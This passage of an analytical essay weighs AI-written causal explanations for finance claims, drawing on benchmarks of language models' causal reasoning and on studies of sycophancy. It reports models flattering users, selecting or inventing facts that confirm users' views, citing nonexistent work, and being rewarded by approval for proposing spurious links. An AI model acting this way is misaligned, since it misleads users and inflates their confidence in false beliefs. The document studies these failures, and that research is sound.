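The agent that proposed 280 accounting formulas had to explain each one before a program tested it. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, reversed that order. They first had a computer combine items from company accounts into 31,460 possible predictors of share returns, or signals. Removing duplicates and signals with too little data left 17,074.

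Of the 17,074 inputs to this process, 7,102 passed a first test of significance. Stricter ways of sorting and weighting the shares cut the number to 640, and adjusting for six factors already known to explain returns cut it to 183. Comparison with the most similar published predictors left 96, or 0.6% of the original total. The whole process took about a day of computing and used no theory.

Language models then supplied the theories. One model named each signal, and another wrote an academic paper about it, with an abstract, an introduction, results and citations. It was told to write about 300 words on "economic mechanisms linking the signal to returns". The published version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), has 95 signals instead of 96. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*,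 Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers for each signal, or 380 in total, in roughly 12 hours.

The four papers on each signal report the same results but explain them differently. Novy-Marx and Velikov had the model attribute the returns to the slow spread of information among investors in one paper, to companies' production decisions in the second and to consumption in the third, and let it use any theory in the fourth. A pattern may have more than one cause, but these cannot all be the main one. If the returns exist only because investors are slow to react, a paper that presents them as a fair reward for risk is wrong.

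Even the names could mislead. One signal in the 2025 version is the change in a company's common stock divided by its cost of goods sold. The model called it the "Inventory Efficiency Ratio", although it contains no figure for inventories. A reader who saw the name first would start with a partial explanation of something the signal doesn't measure.

Novy-Marx and Velikov listed the papers under the author name "I. M. Harking". The psychologist Norbert Kerr introduced the term HARKing in 1998, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher who does this finds a pattern, invents a hypothesis that predicts it, and presents the pattern as a successful test. But the test could not have failed, because a different pattern would have led to a different hypothesis.

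Thinking of a theory after seeing the data is not a fault in itself. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who according to legend thought of gravity after seeing an apple fall. His theory also explained the tides and the motion of the planets, though he had not devised it to do so. Novy-Marx and Velikov propose judging an economic story partly by what it predicts beyond the finding that prompted it.

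By the odds rule, a convincing explanation is weak evidence for a theory if the model can easily produce one for rival theories too. Suppose that exactly one of four theories is right and each has a 25% chance. If the model can write a convincing paper for any of them, true or false, then the likelihood ratio of a convincing paper is 1 and every theory stays at 25%. Someone who reads all four papers can see this, but a user who asks a model for an explanation usually gets only one and may come away nearly certain that it is right.

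The same reasoning applies to whether there is a link at all. If the model had proposed that late payment raises sales, it could have explained that retailers who keep their cash longer have more to spend on stock and advertising. The investor would probably have found that convincing too.

Unlike in HARKing, the model generated its claim before the investor looked at the accounts. But the model may have reproduced the pattern from its training text instead of predicting it.

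Novy-Marx and Velikov's experiment shows that theories have become very easy to produce, but it does not measure how persuasive the papers are. The 2025 version describes an evaluation of the theories as still in progress and reports no test with readers, and some of the papers' citations were to work that doesn't exist. The signals had also survived strict tests, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well a model explains pure noise.

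### When a known mechanism does raise the odds

A mechanism counts for more when someone has tested its steps separately. In drug development, for example, genetic studies can independently link the protein a drug acts on to the disease, by showing that people born with certain variants of the protein's gene get the disease more or less often. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the Impact of Genetic Evidence on Clinical Success*, found that drug programmes with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical development as programmes without it.

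Medicine also has mechanisms that failed because of a single untested step. Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats die more often, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats, on the untested assumption that this would prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

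Financial economists have much less chance to test their mechanisms step by step. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, asked whether economists' theories help anyway. They took 173 predictors of share returns from academic journals. For each one, they searched about 29,000 accounting ratios, without using theory, for those that had been statistically significant over the same years. After those years, the published predictors kept about 52% of their original return, and the ratios chosen without theory kept 50%.

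Predictors that the journals attributed to risk lost 66% of their return, compared with 43% for the rest. The difference is barely significant, because only 34 of the 173 predictors were risk-based, but its direction is unexpected. In a risk-based explanation, investors earn more on certain shares because those shares are more dangerous to hold. Such returns ought to last, since investors who learn of the danger have no reason to accept less for it. Among the 24 predictors that came with a mathematical model, those with the most elaborate models did worst. One of these rested on a detailed simulation of how companies use real estate, which matched many features of the US economy. The predictor earned only 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023.

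Predictors whose discoverers took no position on the cause did slightly better than the mined ratios. One discoverer, for example, wrote that "it is not at all clear why" small companies have higher returns. The discoverers' caution may have little to do with the better results, because many of these predictors use past share prices, which the mined accounting ratios left out.

Every predictor in the comparison, published or mined, had already passed a significance test, so Chen and colleagues measured what a theory adds to a statistical result. That limits how far the comparison applies to the investor, who has hardly any statistical result for a theory to add to. A theory might be worth more at this earlier stage, when it guides the choice of what to examine.

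Some of their evidence supports this. They also mined 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' ticker symbols, such as shares whose symbol begins with A against shares whose symbol begins with B. The portfolios that had looked significant earned roughly nothing afterwards. So it helped to know that a company's accounts bear on its value and that its ticker symbol doesn't. This is very crude causal knowledge, but it made far more difference than the detailed theories did.

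That sort of knowledge is no reason to raise the probability of the late-payment claim, because its starting probability of 3% comes from accounting formulas that all have some connection with a company's value.

### What the explanation is worth to the investor

Suppose that 90% of real links and 60% of false ones come with an explanation that the investor finds convincing. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Of 1,000 proposals like this one, 30 would be real and 970 false. A convincing explanation would accompany 27 of the real links and 582 of the false ones. Only 27 of the 609 convincing explanations would therefore belong to real links, so finding the explanation convincing raises the probability that the link is real from 3% to 4.4%.

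Both rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. The 60% may well be too low for a model that can write four theories for any pattern. If 85% of false links came with a convincing explanation, the probability would rise only to 3.2%. Judging explanations more accurately would help more than getting better explanations. If the credit manager accepted the explanations for 90% of real links but only 30% of false ones, the manager's approval would raise the probability to 8.5%.

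Merely having an explanation doesn't count in a formula's favor, because all 280 formulas used to calculate the 3% had one too. The ratio of 1.5 applies to an explanation that convinces the investor when some others would not.

On the same assumptions, an unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence than a convincing one. Unconvincing explanations would come with 10% of real links and 40% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/4, so seeing one would reduce the probability that a link is real from 3% to about 0.8%. Explanations are therefore more useful for discarding proposals than for supporting them. The investor found nothing wrong with the story about suppliers, so the probability that the late-payment claim is true remains 4.4%.

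## How far to trust a model's causal judgement

The investor could also ask a model whether late payment lowers sales. The model that proposed the link would almost certainly answer yes, but a second model might give a more independent answer. Researchers have tested many models' causal judgement, and scores range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing, largely because the tests involve different tasks.

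In some tests, researchers ask a model for causes that are already well known. In others, they tell it which factors affect which and leave it to work out what follows. They also give models data, such as patient records, and ask whether a treatment worked, or describe a few suggestive events and ask whether they are connected. The late-payment question is most like the last kind of test, because the investor has only two years of accounts and nobody has established what affects what.

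### Known causes and stated structures

Kıcıman and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could infer causal relationships from the names of the variables alone, and did so better than traditional statistical methods (recounted in Du, Chen and colleagues, *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, 2025). The examples were matters of common sense, so the models were probably recalling many of the answers from their training text. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the accuracy of older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, fell steadily as the questions drew on more recent texts.

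In *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 99% of the original questions, which were simple ones about causes. When asked whether chains of causes were valid, the same models scored 56%, 59% and 49%, where guessing would give about 50%. Grok 4 did better, at 77%. Language models wrote the faulty chains by altering sound ones, so some of the supposed errors may be debatable, though graduate students checked them. Even so, a model can know what caused an event and still misjudge an account of how it happened. This matters for the investor, who has only an account to go on.

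Corr2Cause, another early benchmark, gives a model the correlations between variables and tests whether it can work out which causal conclusions follow. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports that early models scored close to chance. Extra training on the benchmark raised the scores, but *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that these models failed when researchers merely relabelled the variables. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better.

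Each question in CLadder, a benchmark released in 2023, describes what affects what, gives some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether an action would make an outcome more likely. GPT-3.5 answered 52.2% correctly and GPT-4 62.0%, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026). Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. A program builds CLadder's questions from templates that leave clues to the answers. In many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer. A simple classifier that learned only such surface features averaged 87%. Clarke and colleagues also deleted the background conditions and the sentences that set out the causal structure.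 Formal causal reasoning can't settle the questions without them, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points.

A model might still reason properly when it has the causal structure and use a shortcut when it does not. But models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar design and wording. A high CLadder score is therefore poor evidence that a model will reason well about structures it meets elsewhere.

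### Two possible causes of one effect

Suppose a shop's sales always fall if its suppliers stop delivering or a rival opens next door, and fall for no other reason. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, independently of the other.

Once sales have fallen, the probability that the suppliers stopped delivering is 56% (0.20/0.36). If the shopkeeper then learns that a rival has opened, that probability returns to 20%, because the rival already accounts for the fall. Statisticians use the term "explaining away" when evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another cause of the same effect. If the shopkeeper learns instead that no rival has opened, the suppliers must be responsible, and the probability rises to 100%.

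People explain away too little. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect, set in stories about the weather, the economy and society. The study measured how much less likely a cause seemed when the other cause was present than when it was absent. This difference, which is 80 percentage points in the shop example, was about 10 among the students and much larger for most models. Unlike most models, the students also tended to treat one cause as a sign of the other, although the stories presented them as independent.

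Several of these models are fairly recent. An earlier study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), included OpenAI's o3 and the GPT-5 family. It found that 24 of 30 models and settings showed more "explaining away" than people did, meaning a larger drop in the estimated probability of one cause after another cause of the same effect was confirmed. Irrelevant sentences in the question weakened explaining away in many models, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

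The stories gave no figures for how common or how strong the causes were, so no single answer was correct, and the comparison rests on patterns across answers. The models look weaker in one of these patterns, because most of them treated the listed causes as almost the only ones, whereas the students allowed for unlisted causes.

That difference can matter a great deal. Suppose the shop's sales also have a 30% chance of falling for some other reason. If no rival has opened, this lowers the probability that the suppliers are responsible from 100% to 45%. Dettki and colleagues did not tell either group whether to consider unmentioned causes, so neither approach was wrong in their test. Ignoring such causes would be wrong for the investor, who fears that the model left out weak demand.

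### Data on a drug that makes no difference

A causal illusion is a belief in a causal link that the evidence does not support. Psychologists study it by showing people a series of patients, some of whom took a drug and some of whom recovered, and asking how well the drug works. Carro and colleagues adapted this task for three models and wrote 1,000 cases in which the drug made no difference. Each case listed between 20 and 100 patients. This is their illustration of such a result, with larger numbers:

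| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the drug | 40 | 60 |

The recovery rate is 40% (40/100) both with the drug and without it, so the difference is zero. The 40 recoveries in the top left cell are not enough on their own to tell whether the drug works.

The models rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 0 meant it did not work and 50 meant it was "quite effective". The correct rating was always 0. GPT-4o mini averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. GPT-4o mini never answered 0, while Claude did so in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%.

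A reluctance to write "0", the correct answer, does not explain the models' average rating of 76. It may have contributed, since Carro and colleagues concede that models may avoid extreme numbers, and every error raises the average because 0 is the bottom of the scale. Knowledge of real medicine does not explain the result either. Some cases used treatments that do work, such as paracetamol for fever, but the models rated invented drugs no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher. Evidence from 20 patients may also not be enough to rule out a small effect. The more serious limits are that no people took the same test and that all three models are now old.

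Du and colleagues tested models on data with more elaborate traps. In one example, a treatment that harms both young and old patients seems to help overall, because age affects both who takes it and who recovers. Across 15 such challenges, the best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 40.7% of the marks when it answered directly and 43.0% when it wrote code to analyse the data.

A product's name could outweigh the data in a model's causal judgement. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink's health effects, calling the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial every time. Each model was therefore right for two of the four combinations of name and data, no better than if it had ignored the data. In a small pilot reported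 in *The Illusion of Causality in LLMs* (Akiba, 2026), a model reliably picked the correct causal structure when the variables had meaningful names, but often failed on identical numbers when the names were codes.

The models also gave causal explanations for random variation. Du and colleagues gave them the success rates of men and women who had applied for Dutch research grants. Every model tested attributed the gap to either bias or a statistical paradox, but a careful analysis found no paradox and no evidence of bias within any discipline.

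Newer models do much better with data when they work as agents. In one set of results from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% and GPT-5.5 had 81.0%. Du and colleagues used different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but 43% is clearly out of date as a limit on what models can do with data and code. A strong agent would probably avoid the obvious mistakes with the investor's accounts, but it could not supply the delivery records they lack.

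### Events that only look connected

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the investor's situation. Illusory pattern perception means seeing a meaningful relationship in evidence that is random, unrelated or too weak to support one. The researchers gave nine models three tasks that psychologists had used with people, and recruited about 100 people per task for comparison.

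In the first task, participants read 39 statements about two groups of forest animals and chose a teammate from one group. One group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the other had 9 good and 4 bad. The proportions are the same, so the animals' behaviour gives no reason to think either group is better. The second task used the same design, but participants read news about two companies and chose which company's shares to buy. One company had 16 positive and 8 negative reports, and the other had 8 positive and 4 negative.

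In the third task, which concerned causes, participants read two scenarios and rated how far the events in each were connected, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 labelled "uncertain". In one scenario, the reader is due for promotion, but emails between the boss and a coworker jump in number the day before the meeting, and the reader does not get the promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners all stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies then raise their prices sharply. The reader owns shares in one of the companies and makes money.

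| Measure | Neutral answer | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the animal group with fewer statements | 50% | 46% | 13% | 12% |
| Chose the company with fewer statements | 50% | 40% | 9% | 43% |
| Average rating of the connection | 4 | 4.34 | 5.54 | 6.24 |

The two choice tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. A good record over 26 cases is more certain than the same record over 13, so a cautious person might reasonably prefer the larger group. A forced choice also exaggerates slight preferences, because a model that slightly favours one option may pick it nearly every time. When Mai and colleagues gave the smaller animal group the better record, with 69% good deeds against 67%, GPT-5.2 still chose it only 31% of the time. But that difference is so small that the extra certainty about the larger group could still justify preferring it.

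The midpoint of the rating scale is also disputable as a threshold. Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as a sign of an illusion because the evidence is inconclusive. But when the families of three competitors stay at the same place and all three companies then raise their prices, a reasonable person may suspect collusion. No fact in the scenario makes 4 the correct answer, and even the human participants averaged above 4.

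The controls avoid this problem because they compare a model's ratings with its own ratings in other conditions. In one condition, the timing counted against a connection, because the boss had decided on the promotion before the emails increased and the companies had set their prices before the visits. GPT-5.2's average rating fell from 6.24 to 2.55. In another condition, records showed that the coworker had influenced the committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay, and the average rose to 6.98.

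The sharp fall shows that GPT-5.2 was sensitive to the evidence and did not see connections everywhere. But suggestive timing alone moved it 83% of the way from its rating with contrary evidence to its rating with documented proof, so it rated a merely suspicious link almost as highly as a documented one. Mai and colleagues report no such controls for people, so it is unknown whether people draw this distinction better. GPT-5.2 also gave high ratings beyond the original two scenarios, averaging 6.17 when the researchers extended the set to ten.

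Asking the models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's but did not close the gap. On average, the models had rated the connection about 24% higher than people did, and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 11%. The models also chose the smaller group at rates closer to people's, though still 20 percentage points lower in the animal task and 6 points lower in the company task.

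A more specific instruction to outline other explanations, weigh the evidence on both sides and admit uncertainty also lowered the ratings of three small open models, by 17% to 26%. Mai and colleagues then identified the internal features whose activity this instruction had changed most. Adjusting ten of those features, without the instruction, lowered a small Llama model's rating from 5.94 to 4.48. Part of that drop may have little to do with causal reasoning, because adjusting ten random features also lowered the rating, to 5.31.

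### Reading order as cause, and finding too many links

Between 24% and 33% of the explanations that the three small models in that study gave for their ratings relied on the events having happened close together. The order in which a text mentions events can also mislead a model. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) generated about 2,500 short stories that each contained a chain of causes. Some stories told the chain forwards and others told it backwards. One backwards story began with a charity fundraiser, then gave a successful wine tasting as its cause and an art exhibition as the cause of the wine tasting.

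The stories stated every link plainly, and human readers who checked 100 of them recovered the correct order 98% of the time. GPT-4o did very well on stories that told events in causal order but much worse on those told in reverse, where it often took the event mentioned first to be the cause. It also tended to ignore stories that contradicted common knowledge. In one example, a stressful job led to lack of sleep, which made a woman happier. A model that relies on what usually happens will wrongly answer that the job did not make her happier.

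GPT-4o largely avoided both errors when the researchers had it write out the whole chain of causes and took the answer from that chain. The improvement disappeared when they gave the model its own chain with a backward story and asked again. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may read such stories better. The investor should still be wary of any source that describes late payments first and falling sales afterwards, since a model may have learned the link from many articles written in that order.

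Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, put about 2.5 million questions of the form "does A directly cause B?" to 12 models with publicly available weights. They compared the answers with six published causal networks from fields such as medicine and ecology. For example, exposure to a virus causes infection, which causes a positive test. Exposure affects the test only through infection, so the correct answer to "does exposure directly cause a positive test?" is no.

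The models reported direct links far too often. They called 40.0% of indirect links direct, and they also accepted 36.0% of links that ran the other way and 28.2% of other pairs with no direct link. Many of those other pairs had no link at all in the published networks. Such pairs vastly outnumber the real links, so the models proposed far more false links than real ones. In the largest network, which has 186 variables, fewer than 2 in 100 of the proposed links were correct.

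Confusing indirect causes with direct ones would do the investor little harm. If late payment lowers sales by leaving shelves empty, it still lowers sales. Reversed links are a greater concern, because falling sales may make retailers pay late. Letting the models choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link" did not reliably solve the problem. In the largest network, Llama 3.3 70B gave a direction to 91% of the pairs that had no direct link. It also identified none of the links that ran from the second variable in the question to the first.

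The models' stated confidence did not help identify errors. They reported at least 80% confidence in more than 80% of their false answers on indirect and reversed links, and across all questions they tended to be more confident when wrong than when right. Agreement across five versions of the prompt seemed to be a better signal, though six networks were too few to establish the difference statistically. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the links that the larger models supported in at least four of the five versions, the share of correct links rose from 25% to only 33%.

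The published networks may omit real links, but this cannot easily explain the reversed answers, because in those cases the network records a link between the two variables in the opposite direction. None of the 12 models is close to the current frontier. Larger models did better than smaller ones on five of the six networks, but they too gave too many yes answers.

### Whether stating the structure is enough

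Many of these results are consistent with the simple view that models reason well when a question states the causal structure and see too many causal links when it doesn't. Most models handled two stated causes better than students did, but models also gave high ratings to useless drugs and suspicious emails.

The most direct test comes from Du and colleagues, who asked about the same kinds of trap with fewer and fewer hints. In the easiest version, they named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it. In the hardest, they asked only whether one thing affected the other. From the easiest questions to the hardest, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% to 17.8% without code and from 56.7% to 32.8% with it. Part of the fall may come from the marking, because a model earned full marks on some challenges only if it discussed the trap, and they told it to do so in the easiest questions.

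Other results suggest that stating the causal structure is not enough. GPT-4o misread the backward stories even though they stated every link. The models barely needed the structure to score high on CLadder, and they failed on CounterBench even when they were given it.

Models also do not always infer too many causal links when the structure is open. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six business scenarios in which AI adoption correlated with an outcome but the evidence could not establish causation. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion and explained why in 92% to 100% of cases. When asked for practical advice on the same figures, they did so in only 7% to 18%. Among the practical prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale, only 1 response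 in 200 was cautious.

A single follow-up restored most of the models' caution. After Okumura asked them to "reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", between 71% and 100% of their answers met the standard, so they evidently could have listed the problems from the start. But the experiment does not show that these models can tell a real cause from a spurious one, because every scenario called for caution. A model that added the same warnings to any academic question would have scored just as well.

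Researchers also concluded from an older test that models rarely accept false causes. In the test, described in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a question could have several correct answers, and a model passed if it chose no wrong ones. GPT-3.5 passed about 75% of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. However, the questions offered a short list of options, and judging those is much easier than judging a cause that the model proposed itself.

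A model's causal judgement seems to depend at least as much on the request as on the information it is given. Models did better when the prompt made them write out what affects what, look for other explanations or examine the evidence as a researcher would. Asking what everyone else has missed does none of these things and is closer to the practical prompts that produced the least caution.

The figures from Kumar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a second model's "yes" should raise the investor's confidence in the late-payment claim. On five of the six networks, the models recognised between 43% and 60% of the true direct links on average. If a model answers yes to 50% of true links, 36% of reversed ones and 28% of the other pairs, its yes has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 against reverse causation and 1.8 against the other possibilities. The probability that the claim is true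 would then rise from 4.4% to between 6% and 8%.

Even that small rise is too large. Kumar and colleagues asked about every possible pair of variables, most of which nobody would think to link. The investor would be asking about a pair that one model had already linked with a convincing explanation. A second model has probably learned from much of the same text, so it would accept far more than 36% of the false claims the first model proposes. If it accepted 90% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones, its yes would have a likelihood ratio of 1.06, and the probability would rise from 4.4% to 4.6%. The investor ignores so small a change and keeps the probability at 4.4%.

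## How rewarding "edge" reinforces spurious links, and what to reward instead

The investor asked what everyone else had missed, so "probably nothing" would have been a disappointing answer. Suppose users ask 100 questions like this one, and only 3 have a real hidden link to find. Suppose also that users approve of 70% of the answers that propose a link and 30% of those that don't, whether or not the answers are right. The table compares three imaginary models under these assumptions.

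| Model | Links proposed | Real links found | Right answers | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no link" | 0 | 0 | 97 | 30 |
| Proposes a link selectively | 10 | 2 | 91 | 34 |
| Always proposes a link | 100 | At most 3 | At most 3 | 70 |

The model that always proposes a link gets by far the most approval and is wrong at least 97 times. Its proposals are no evidence of a link, because it proposes one whether or not it exists. The selective model proposes a link for 2 of the 3 questions that have one and for 8 of the 97 that don't. Its proposals therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 8, which raises the probability of a link from 3% to 20%, but it gets barely more approval than the model that never proposes one.

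Approval can encourage sycophancy, and with it spurious links, in three ways. Within one conversation, a user's hints can change the answer without changing the model. Users can return to the models that please them. And developers can train a model on users' ratings, which changes its answers for everybody.

### Hints within one conversation

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how much a user's stated view affects the answers of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On one set of two-choice survey questions, the model chose the answer that matched the user's view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong or alternative answer to a factual question. The model's final answer was correct 59.6% of the time.

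A model can also mislead a user without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) attribute this to how the model selects examples. They imagine a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly and tells a chatbot their hypothesis, and the chatbot responds with an example. A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from what would be expected if the hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from what actually occurs. The user treats the sycophantic chatbot's example as independent evidence.

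The figures used earlier to introduce the odds rule illustrate the effect. A claim starts at 20%, and a confirming example turns up 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each confirming example therefore multiplies the odds by 3, and each example that doesn't confirm the claim halves them. Suppose the claim is false and the user does the arithmetic correctly. Ten typical examples from the real world would include two that confirm the claim, and the user's probability would fall to about 1%. Ten typical examples from the sycophantic chatbot would include six that confirm it, and the probability would rise to 92%.

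Batista and Griffiths also prove that such a chatbot brings users as a group no closer to the truth. Suppose users state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it. If they all give a claim a 20% chance of being true, one in five tells the chatbot that it is true. The chance of a confirming example is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. Users who see one raise their belief to 43%, and the other 72% of users lower theirs to 11%. The average belief is 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, which is still 20%.

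The general proof works the same way. Bayes' rule divides by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is the average of its probability under each hypothesis, weighted by how strongly the user believes that hypothesis. Users state hypotheses in those same proportions, so the sycophantic chatbot produces examples with overall probability P(E). The two terms cancel, and the average belief in each hypothesis stays the same over any number of rounds. But a user who keeps to one hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

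Real chatbots may not choose examples this way, so Batista and Griffiths ran an experiment based on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They told 557 online participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. People usually guess something narrow, such as "even numbers that increase by two", and then look for examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. The true rule in this version was only that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1.

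Each participant was randomly assigned one of five versions of the chatbot. One chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, and another chose sequences that contradicted the guess but still obeyed the true rule, such as 2-8-14. A third took even numbers from a prepared random list, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
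|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The fifth version praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule.

Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Batista and Griffiths had not planned this comparison, but the difference is much too large to be likely by chance. Their planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker support. Among participants who saw contradicting examples, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who saw fitting examples and 5.9% of those who used the default chatbot. The difference from 8.4% was not statistically significant, and the difference from 5.9% was only just significant in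 a test that looked for a difference in only one direction.

The default chatbot also didn't differ significantly from the one that chose fitting examples, in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that the latter would have "similar or" stronger effects. The result fits, but a prediction that allows for no difference is hard to refute. A further test found the two discovery rates equivalent, but only in the sense that they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is a generous margin when one of the rates is 5.9%.

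The results for confidence were clearer. Confidence rose with the default chatbot and with fitting examples and fell with contradicting ones, and these differences were far too large to be due to chance. Even among participants who never found the rule, fitting examples raised confidence by 10.5 points.

Random examples may have worked better than contradicting ones because they challenge several wrong ideas at once. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", whereas a random list will soon include a sequence that goes down. The chatbot that gave random examples was probably not the most pleasant to use, since its users lost the most confidence and 16.1% of them never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples.

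Wason's puzzle is abstract and little depended on the answer, so beliefs about suppliers or politics may respond differently. But the investor's position is similar in one respect, because a chatbot can give true examples of retailers that paid late and then sold less without mentioning those that paid late and did well.

### When the conversation goes on

Longer conversations can have more serious effects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 documented cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. One man believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. To test whether poor reasoning was to blame, Chandra and colleagues simulated users who reason perfectly.

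Each simulated user starts undecided between a truth and a falsehood and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In every round, the user states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, and makes it up if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

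This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with a chatbot that was sycophantic in every round. Even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. Each fact multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (0.6/0.4), but twelve more facts on one side than on the other can take a user from 50% to 99%. The user's early opinions affect which facts come next, and those facts then make the same opinions more likely.

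Limiting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common but did not prevent them. If each of the two facts has a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood, at least one does so 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that looks for a true fact to support a mistaken user can therefore find one in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% if it chose a fact at random.

Warning the users also helped but again didn't solve the problem. The warned users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. They were misled much less often, and they could detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot. A moderately sycophantic one still misled more of them than an impartial chatbot did. A sycophantic chatbot that could use only true facts misled the warned users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than constant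 invention.

These simulations do not show how common the problem is among real people. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, and the simulated users, unlike real ones, cannot check anything outside the chatbot. A low base rate also gives some protection. A user who starts at 3% would need an excess of twenty such facts to reach 99%.

### Which model users return to

If people prefer agreeable models, companies have a reason to supply them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared answers that affirmed users in personal conflicts with answers that did not. They report that participants rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and rated their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

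Rathje, Ye and colleagues found a similar preference in politics. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, they ran three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, one chatbot validated the participant's view, one challenged it and one had no special instructions. Batista and Griffiths write that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

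Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Participants gave this version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the model with no special instructions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the model with no special instructions.

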